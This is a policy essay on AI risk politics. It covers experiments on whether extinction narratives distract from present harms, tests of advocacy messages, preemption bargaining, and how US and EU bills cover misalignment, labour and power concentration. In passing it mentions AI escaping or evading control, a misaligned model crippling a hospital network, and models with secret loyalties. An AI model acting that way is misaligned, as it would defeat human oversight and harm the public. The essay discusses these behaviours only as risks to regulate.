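The best evidence on the public comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024, and published their predictions before collecting the data. All the participants were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

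One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

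Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. If catastrophic headlines distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should rate these harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the differences.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | First test | Repeat in Study 3 |
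|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Their impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

Five of the six differences are positive, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, but only the first is statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Hoes and Gilardi needed that correction because they tested 69 predictions, and at a 5% threshold about three would come out significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

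The fall of 0.42 is the only result that fits the distraction hypothesis. It narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051) and disappeared in Study 3, a larger repeat. But half the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so Study 3 can't rule out an effect in Britain.

The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, as intended, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Even so, people in Study 3 rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophes. They also thought the two would matter about equally if they happened, which is strange because the catastrophes include the end of humanity. A ten-point scale may not leave enough room for very bad outcomes.

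Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about how legislators and funders divide their attention. Participants could give two harms the same high rating, but an hour of a Senate hearing spent on one can't be spent on the other. Participants also read the headlines only once, whereas lobbying goes on for years, and none of them was deciding which bill to write or which charity to fund.

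### Which messages make people act

Campaigners want to know which harms people will act on. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, share safety advocates' fear of extinction but doubt that talking about it will move the public to act. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

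Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, which worked most consistently. Existential risk came last overall but fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's abstract overstates the result when it puts existential risk last "across all demographics".

Respondents had to choose between messages, so the results rank the messages without showing how strong any of them is. Even if all 18 would have persuaded people to write to Congress, one would still have come last. Respondents also only said what would move them, and didn't have to act on it.

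The Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, describes in its funding proposal on Manifund a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything about it. In March 2026, the group published a trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms and could sign a real petition for AI regulation. Environmental harm reportedly scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, compared with 58 for job loss and 14 for human extinction. More than a quarter of the participants reportedly signed the petition.

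Those scores don't mean that environmental harm moved people seven times as much as extinction. Two harms can score far apart on an index even if 30% of readers signed after reading about one and 25% after reading about the other. If the trial kept the eight groups in its original plan, each had about 430 people, and a difference between two groups of less than about six percentage points in the share who signed could easily be chance.

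Messages about extinction did badly in both tests. Messages about jobs came first in America but well behind environmental harm in Britain. The American test had no environmental theme, so environmental harm couldn't have beaten jobs there. Both tests took place before the Hugging Face break-in, and messages about losing control of AI might do better now that campaigners have a real case to point to.

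### Why worried people may do nothing

Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI. In a 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. The two worries are about equally common, yet in the American message test one theme came first and the other last. A campaigner therefore can't infer how many people will act on a harm from how many worry about it.

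The paper offers three psychological explanations for why extinction messages fail. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate exponential growth, and they respond best to dangers they can connect with their own lives. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is an obvious counterexample because it influenced public opinion even though its subject was mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. If they are right, extinction messages fail mostly because the danger is unfamiliar, and it could become more familiar.

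Collective action on jobs faces a different obstacle. In focus groups, people cared deeply about losing work but often thought it was up to them to retrain. An accountant who fears for her job may therefore sign up for an evening course instead of writing to her representative. People can more easily act together on environmental harm when it comes from a data centre, because the building is in a specific place and the council has to vote on it.

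Being specific seems to help optimistic messages too. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), based on a consultancy's survey of 2,004 British adults, found that the promise of shorter waiting times in the health service was more persuasive than grand visions of how AI might transform society.

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) concluded that politicizing AI reduces its potential to mobilize people. They ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and tracked whether they signed real petitions on Change.org. Respondents knew little about AI and automation, but they expected both to hurt workers and wanted the government to act.

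None of this shows which danger is greatest. People who live beside a chemical plant may protest its smell and ignore a corroded valve that could kill them all. The council can learn from the protest what residents have noticed, but it needs an engineer to learn about the valve. Public pressure still matters to legislators, because a law can't reduce any risk unless it passes. The message tests can therefore help them estimate a bill's chances of passing, but not how much harm it would prevent.

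### Should safety advocates make a separate deal?

If the public acts on worries about jobs and children rather than extinction, safety advocates may find that present harms distract legislators from catastrophic ones, the opposite of what AlgorithmWatch fears.

In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, the policy writer Leicht predicted in October 2025 that a politician who worries about children could pass a law on chatbots without mentioning frontier models. Safety advocates might persuade her to add a clause about testing those models, but her negotiators could drop it at the last minute to win a vote. Leicht doubted that child-safety groups would risk their own bill to save the clause. He also expected political committees funded by the AI industry to attack such clauses, because few voters would notice if the clauses disappeared.

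Leicht proposed a deal with the accelerationists, who wanted preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Safety advocates would accept preemption of a fairly broad range of state AI laws, and in exchange Congress would pass narrow but strong rules for frontier models. Dean Ball had already drafted a similar bill. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) combined transparency rules for frontier AI with a three-year "learning period" meant to prevent a patchwork of state regulation. Leicht thought safety advocates would need more than transparency, such as light testing before release.

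Shakeel Hashim, who writes for Transformer, called the deal "a terrible idea". Supporters of an earlier ban on state AI laws couldn't get 50 votes in the Senate, and future attempts would probably need 60. Democrats would demand exceptions for child safety and other causes, and each exception would lose Republican votes. Hashim also thought that if safety advocates abandoned their allies, they would look like the industry's friends and have no help in the next fight. He preferred a smaller trade, in which Congress would pass rules on frontier safety and override state laws only on that subject.

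Leicht and Hashim agree that more prominent issues will probably leave frontier safety with little attention. Leicht concludes that safety advocates should make a deal before they lose influence, while Hashim thinks they will need their allies even more.

A rough calculation shows where they differ. Suppose a testing rule for frontier models has a 5% chance of passing alone, and a child-safety bill has a 40% chance. If advocates attach the rule to the bill and the rule has a 25% chance of surviving the bargaining, its chance of becoming law rises to 10%. If its chance of surviving is only 5%, as a pessimist like Leicht might expect, its chance of becoming law falls to 2%. A deal with accelerationists would be the best option if it had a 20% chance of passing, but Hashim would put the figure far lower. The choice therefore depends on how loyal the allies are and how many senators would vote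 for the deal.

### The left and right on one stage

On 15 September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for human control of AI, organised the event. The speakers also included senators from both parties, the head of a teachers' union and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, according to Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (2026).

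This is a problem for Leicht's prediction. He saw no good reason for a politician who cared mainly about jobs to support a policy on frontier risk. Sanders had spent the previous year warning about jobs, but then he talked about AI escaping human control and announced his bill to ban superintelligence. Leicht had also doubted that a warning shot would help safety advocates much, but the events of that summer and the alarm among AI companies' own leaders seem to have made frontier safety a popular subject, at least for a while.

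But the two men agreed on very little beyond the danger. Sanders wanted a law and binding international rules, and WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that he hoped Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted Trump to act without Congress and called for Chinese nationals to be removed from American laboratories. It is hard to write one bill that satisfies both positions on China. Leicht had warned that it would be much easier to unite such a coalition against something than behind a specific policy.

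Congress's response also fits Leicht's view. That week the House was due to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which is meant to protect households from higher electricity costs caused by data centres. Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing to regulate AI itself would mean losing the race to China. So in a month full of warnings about losing control of AI, the bill closest to a vote was about electricity costs, which should reassure anyone who fears that talk of extinction makes legislators forget about present harms.

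### Who got a deal

Negotiations over preemption also support Leicht's argument. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposed the talks, described a rumoured bargain between the White House and Senator Marsha Blackburn. It would have combined two child-safety bills with the NO FAKES Act, which deals with digital imitations of people. In return, states would have lost the power to regulate the subjects those bills covered. Hashim recommended this kind of narrow trade, but this one dealt with child safety and digital imitations instead of frontier safety.

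The White House's AI policy framework had a similar gap. In *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, thezvi objected that the White House plan would override state laws where they mattered most and replace them with "essentially nothing". The plan mentioned catastrophic risk only as a matter of national security. Leicht's plan has the same weakness, since accelerationists might accept the preemption of state laws and offer little in return.

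Another federal bill, GAAIA, came closer to what Leicht and Ball wanted. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Representative Lori Trahan had strongly supported more oversight of AI but accepted broad preemption as part of a compromise. This suggests Hashim was too quick to assume that no deal could attract people on her side. But the bill has 45 sections, including some on schools and labour-market data, so frontier safety is one subject among many. Leicht had advised against bills like this because negotiators can remove any section that few voters care about.

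### Money and the midterms

Leicht's warning about political money has held up less well. Leading the Future, a political committee that supports faster AI development, started with $100 million, or only about $230,000 for each of the 435 House seats. Leicht expected it to copy Fairshake, a cryptocurrency committee that spent heavily against a few candidates to make other politicians afraid to oppose it. Many congressional offices might then stop talking to safety organisations even if the committee spent nothing on their races. Hashim replied that there was only weak evidence that Fairshake had swung elections.

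The first target was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York who had championed the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leicht noted in *The Night Before Preemption* that the attack gave Bores national publicity and a chance to present himself as defending citizens against big technology companies. Safety advocates were also setting up their own committee, and the two sides together had about $150 million.

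By spring 2026, Leicht had largely come to agree with Hashim about the committee. In *Failing the Future*, he wrote that the committee's attacks had brought Bores more support and donations and had pushed its opponents closer together. He added that Bores might still lose and that safety advocates had reason to exaggerate the backlash. But a committee that wants to frighten politicians needs obvious victories, and people were still arguing about whether the attacks had helped or hurt Bores.

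The November midterms can't yet settle the larger dispute, because the new Congress doesn't meet until 3 January 2027. Leicht expected candidates to discover that attacking AI wins votes, which would make the next Congress keen to pass AI laws but less interested in technical rules for frontier models. He will have been right about crowding out if it passes laws on chatbots and data centres but not frontier models, and Hashim will have been right about the allies if unions and child-safety groups insist on a testing rule.

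### Policies that serve several causes

Leicht had explored a less combative approach in spring 2025, in *The New AI Policy Frontier*. He argued that the first generation of safety advocates failed partly because they concentrated on controlling and aligning a few powerful systems. This focus put them in conflict with companies and armed forces and offered little to people worried about work or inequality. He was more hopeful about newer proposals, such as Drago and Laine's, to spread AI's benefits and keep ordinary people economically and politically important.

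Such proposals could reduce the competition for attention, because one measure might serve several causes. Leicht points out that in many stories where misaligned AI causes a catastrophe, political or economic institutions collapse along the way. Someone who fears misalignment therefore has a reason to protect those institutions. Loi and colleagues similarly argue that human rights violations can weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against existential threats.

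He still expected strong opposition, and not only from companies that would profit from leaving people out. Governments dislike giving up control over a technology they consider vital to security, and many workers might prefer a comfortable payment to working beside an AI and seeing every day how little they are needed.

He thought the proposals would need messengers whom the public trusts, such as unions, and small successes that voters could see, to win people over. The union leader at the Pro-Human Assembly was a start toward finding such messengers. A visible success requires a workplace where AI has made people more valuable and where they have kept their jobs long enough to tell others about it.

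## Which risks laws and bills address

Laws are a better guide than speeches to which risks governments have put first, because a law has to set out who must do what. A senator can warn about lost jobs, tyranny and extinction in a single speech. But a risk's appearance in an official document is still weak evidence that a government has put it first. A national AI strategy might list unemployment among twelve challenges, perhaps only for completeness, without requiring anything of any employer or ministry.

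Duties, penalties, budgets and staff are stronger evidence of a government's priorities, because somebody has to give something up for them. Equal spending on wage insurance and model testing wouldn't mean equal priority, though, because wage insurance costs far more. Some of the strongest evidence may be in laws that never mention AI. Doubling unemployment benefits would help displaced workers more than publishing reports on the future of work, but nobody searching for AI laws would find it.

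*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that enforcement is rare. Its writer scored 21 laws, voluntary frameworks and company policies on 29 risks, with 0 for no mention, 1 for only a mention and up to 3 for measures with enforcement. Only 2% of the scores were 3s, nearly all of them for the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act. Alignment and control had the highest average of the eight groups of risks, but at 1.04 it was barely above the score for a mention. Economic and systemic risks had the lowest, at 0.30. The scores are one person's judgements about a hand-picked list, but the gap between the highest and lowest averages is large.

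### A map of a thousand documents

The MIT AI Risk Initiative and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, have studied a much larger collection drawn from AGORA, CSET's archive of laws, regulations, standards and proposals that deal directly with AI. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, used a language model to classify more than 950 of these documents, and in April 2026 the team extended the work to more than 1,000.

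The model scored each document on each of the 24 risks that the 272 experts had rated in the Delphi study. A 1 meant that the document didn't mention the risk, and a 2 meant that it mentioned it briefly without specific measures. A 3, or "good coverage", required clear measures and procedures, usually at least a paragraph of them. The document had to discuss the risk itself. For example, a bill that set up an oversight board got no credit for covering governance failure unless it described how oversight might fail.

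According to CSET, the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. Six documents is a small test for a job of this size. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model sometimes marks a topic as covered just because a document uses governance language. Because this error overstates coverage, it probably doesn't explain why some risks hardly appear. A systematic validation study is still under way.

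Security flaws, governance failure, lack of robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency appeared in the most documents. The welfare of AI systems, risks from many interacting agents, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, centralisation of power and environmental harm appeared in the fewest.

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, looked more closely at the 684 federal documents from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. They counted how many mentioned each risk and how many of those reached good coverage:

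| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws and attacks on AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 72 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Inequality and worse employment | 36 | 7 |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |

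Misalignment in the strict sense appears in 38 documents, only two more than inequality and worse employment, so the table doesn't show that Washington has put alignment first. Most of the attention goes to problems familiar from other software, such as hacking and unreliable results. Some of the rules for these problems would also help with misalignment, since a test for dangerous capabilities is useful whether a person or the AI itself might misuse them.

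Power centralisation had the weakest coverage of the categories closest to the three concerns. Only one of the 684 documents set out detailed measures against it, although it was the second most common worry among the Delphi study's experts. The true gap is probably smaller, because disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale form a separate category, with 130 mentions and 50 cases of good coverage. A bill to limit police use of facial recognition could well fall under that category.

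### What the map leaves out

Most of the documents are American, and many are proposals, which are a poor guide to binding law. A trade group counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about one in nine, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Hung and colleagues also gave every document equal weight, so a minor bill that never got a hearing counted as much as a major executive order.

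AGORA generally leaves out laws that apply to AI without being about it, which can make a sector look less regulated than it is. For example, the experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, yet it appears in fewer than 30% of the federal documents on any broad group of risks. The rules for American banks are in banking law, which is outside the archive, as are many of the rules on wages, mergers and the powers of the president.

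The map is therefore good evidence of which risks AI documents cover, but much weaker evidence of which risks governments have not addressed.

### Laws and bills side by side

Looking at a few individual measures avoids some of these problems because their duties and legal status are easier to see. The table shows these measures as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Concern it mainly serves | What it does or would do | Status |
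|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as amended in 2026 | A little of all three, along with product safety and rights | Bans some uses, regulates high-risk systems and the most powerful models | In force, with high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Misalignment and misuse | Large developers publish safety plans and report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
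| New York's RAISE Act | Misalignment and misuse | Similar to SB 53 | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Misalignment and misuse | Audits, licensed verifiers and emergency orders | In a House committee, with one sponsor rewriting it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Loss of control | A permanent ban, a pause and a new federal department | Unveiled in September 2026, with long odds |
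| Federal attempts to override state laws | None of the three | Lawsuits and funding conditions aimed at state AI laws | Executive action only, no statute |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework for frontier models | Misalignment and misuse | Outside evaluators, at least one with no financial ties to the developer | A company's proposal |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Economic disruption | Large companies report jobs that AI has cut or created | Introduced in the Senate in November 2025 |

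Five of the eight laws and bills mainly address the risk of dangerous models. None is mainly about concentration of control. The only labour bill would require companies to count the harm but not to pay for any of it, though counting is still worthwhile because the layoff figures are so unreliable.

The EU AI Act is the broadest of the laws. It restricts live facial recognition by the police, treats hiring software as high-risk and requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. But it exempts military and national security uses. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, while the amendment postponed those on high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules on hiring software will therefore not protect job applicants until December 2027 at the earliest.

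### The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the most developed American proposal for national safety rules, shows its priorities most clearly in its definition of catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given weapons assistance that wasn't publicly available, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

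A misaligned model that escaped and crippled a hospital network could easily meet the definition. But the definition wouldn't cover the interior minister who used forty thousand obedient agents against opposition donors, because nobody would die, no property would be damaged and she would stay in control of the agents. A bloodless coup might fall outside it for the same reasons. Lost wages, however large, would probably not count either, because they aren't property damage and don't come from one incident.

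The bill has real force within its definition. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office describes a new under secretary of commerce, who would license independent organisations to assess the largest developers, meaning those that in the past three years have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Breaking the rules could cost $1 million per violation per day. A year-long violation could cost a company that only just met the revenue threshold about a fifth of its average annual revenue, compared with 0.7% for a company that earned $50 billion a year.

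However, the bill is far from becoming law. It has been with House committees since 23 July. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. If this Congress doesn't pass the bill before the next one meets on 3 January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

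The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has even stronger penalties, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This is a problem because a prosecutor could argue that the definition describes models already on sale. The definition also covers AI able to overthrow the American government, but doesn't mention officials who might use AI to take over the government.

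### Overriding the states

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier safety laws, but Congress has not. The federal government has mostly tried to stop states from passing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House then turned to executive action. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists three measures, none of them a statute: a December 2025 order that set up a task force to sue states, a legislative framework in March and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission in July.

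Lawsuits and White House opposition may have influenced state AI legislation in ways that a count of statutes would miss. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law, which covered decisions such as hiring, with a weaker version while it faced lawsuits from Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a Republican's bill to make large developers publish safety plans passed a House committee without dissent. It died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Legislators in either state might have changed their minds for other reasons.

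The original FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. Trahan's new version would override only weaker state laws, so California could keep anything stricter. The binding American rules on frontier safety are state laws, so if a federal law replaced them with weaker rules, misalignment would lose much of its lead over the other concerns in the table.

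### Are safety duties easier to write?

One explanation for the pattern is that a law on frontier models has few targets and can identify them with a couple of numbers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the FRONTIER Act starts with models trained using more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as in the state laws. Legislators can also copy from one another. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, found four duties that recur in American and foreign rules: to keep a safety plan, publish it, assess a model's dangerous abilities and reduce the risks.

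A labour law can't do this because it has to apply to thousands of employers, and someone has to decide whether AI was the reason each of them hired fewer people. That helps explain why the Senate's labour bill only requires reports.

Laws and bills neglect concentrated power, even though many of the remedies would apply to the same few developers they already cover. The FRONTIER Act already sends independent assessors into the largest companies with access to unredacted records. One more sentence in the act could ask them to look for secret loyalties, though doing that work would be harder. Trahan's rewrite adds audits of AI systems that help build new models, which shows that sponsors can expand what audits cover.

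### Do the rules belong somewhere else?

Labour policy has its own ministries, committees and budgets, so a legislator who wants to help displaced workers may have no reason to do it in an AI bill. In 2026, for example, Trahan and Obernolte's 269-page draft of a Great American AI Act (GAAIA) covered workforce programmes as well as safety, and as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes how they split it up. Eleven bills cleared the Science Committee in July, while the frontier safety rules went separately to Energy and Commerce. By mid-September none had reached the House floor.

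Committee leaders also defend these boundaries. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming Democratic chairs have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take subjects away from their committees.

This account explains why labour is missing from AI bills, but it doesn't show whether governments are dealing with it elsewhere. The draft's funding suggests a difference in priority. It authorised $100 million a year for the federal centre that tests AI models, while its measures for workers included new questions about AI in official surveys, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. But authorising money only allows Congress to spend it later, and a fair comparison would need to cover the whole labour budget, including changes since 2022 to unemployment insurance, apprenticeships and wage support,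 whether or not they mention AI.

AI laws and bills may leave out concentration of control for a similar reason, since competition law and constitutions already deal with power. This existing coverage is less reassuring, because neither was written to deal with robot armies.

### Do governments avoid limiting their own power?

The most cynical explanation is that the people who write laws won't restrict themselves. The FRONTIER Act is some evidence for this, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". But the exclusion also has an innocent reason, since without it a company that sold AI to the Pentagon might seem to create a catastrophic risk whenever a lawful missile strike killed more than 50 people.

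Under the same bill, the commerce secretary could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The developer could challenge either in court, and Congress would see every order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds. These limits would address much of the fear that a president could use vague safety powers against a company he dislikes, but they would do little to protect citizens from government surveillance that uses AI.

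The MIT and CSET data count against the simplest version of this account. Of the 392 federal documents that mention public administration, 269 give it good coverage, a higher share than for any other sector. Governments evidently write rules about their own use of AI, but the scores don't show whether those rules restrain officials. For example, the archive includes an act on training procurement staff in AI, which may be useful but wouldn't prevent officials from using AI in a coup.

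These explanations do not fully account for how environmental harm is treated. Only 38 of the federal documents mentioned it and only two covered it well, although data centres are easy to identify and limiting them takes no power from the government. Part of the reason may be that it belongs to environmental law. Yet in November 2026 voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, and the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill with protections for electricity customers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Organised public anger seems to have mattered more than whether the rules belonged in an AI bill.

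### What would tell the explanations apart

If the House in the new Congress sets up an AI panel that can work across committee boundaries, and the panel still writes nothing about wages, then those boundaries weren't the main obstacle to legislation on them. If a simple, well-drafted labour rule fails, the difficulty of drafting wasn't the obstacle either. Crowell & Moring expect the new Democratic majorities to press for laws on workers' welfare, so there may soon be a draft.

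Legislators' willingness to limit government power is harder to test, because Democrats will control both chambers while Trump remains president. They have signalled that they will investigate federal agencies' use of AI surveillance. A vote to limit it would show that legislators will restrict a rival's power, but not necessarily their own. A limit that also binds a future Democratic president and has Republican support now would be better evidence. Failure to enact one would prove little, since Trump could veto it and Democrats alone don't have the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

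A legislator with room for one AI bill could run an easier test by offering two amendments to the FRONTIER Act. One would make assessors look for secret loyalties, and the other would require military AI to refuse illegal orders. The first would apply to the few companies the act already covers, while the second would bind the government itself. If colleagues supported the audit but voted against the military rule, they could not easily blame the difficulty of drafting, and she could ask them for their reasons.
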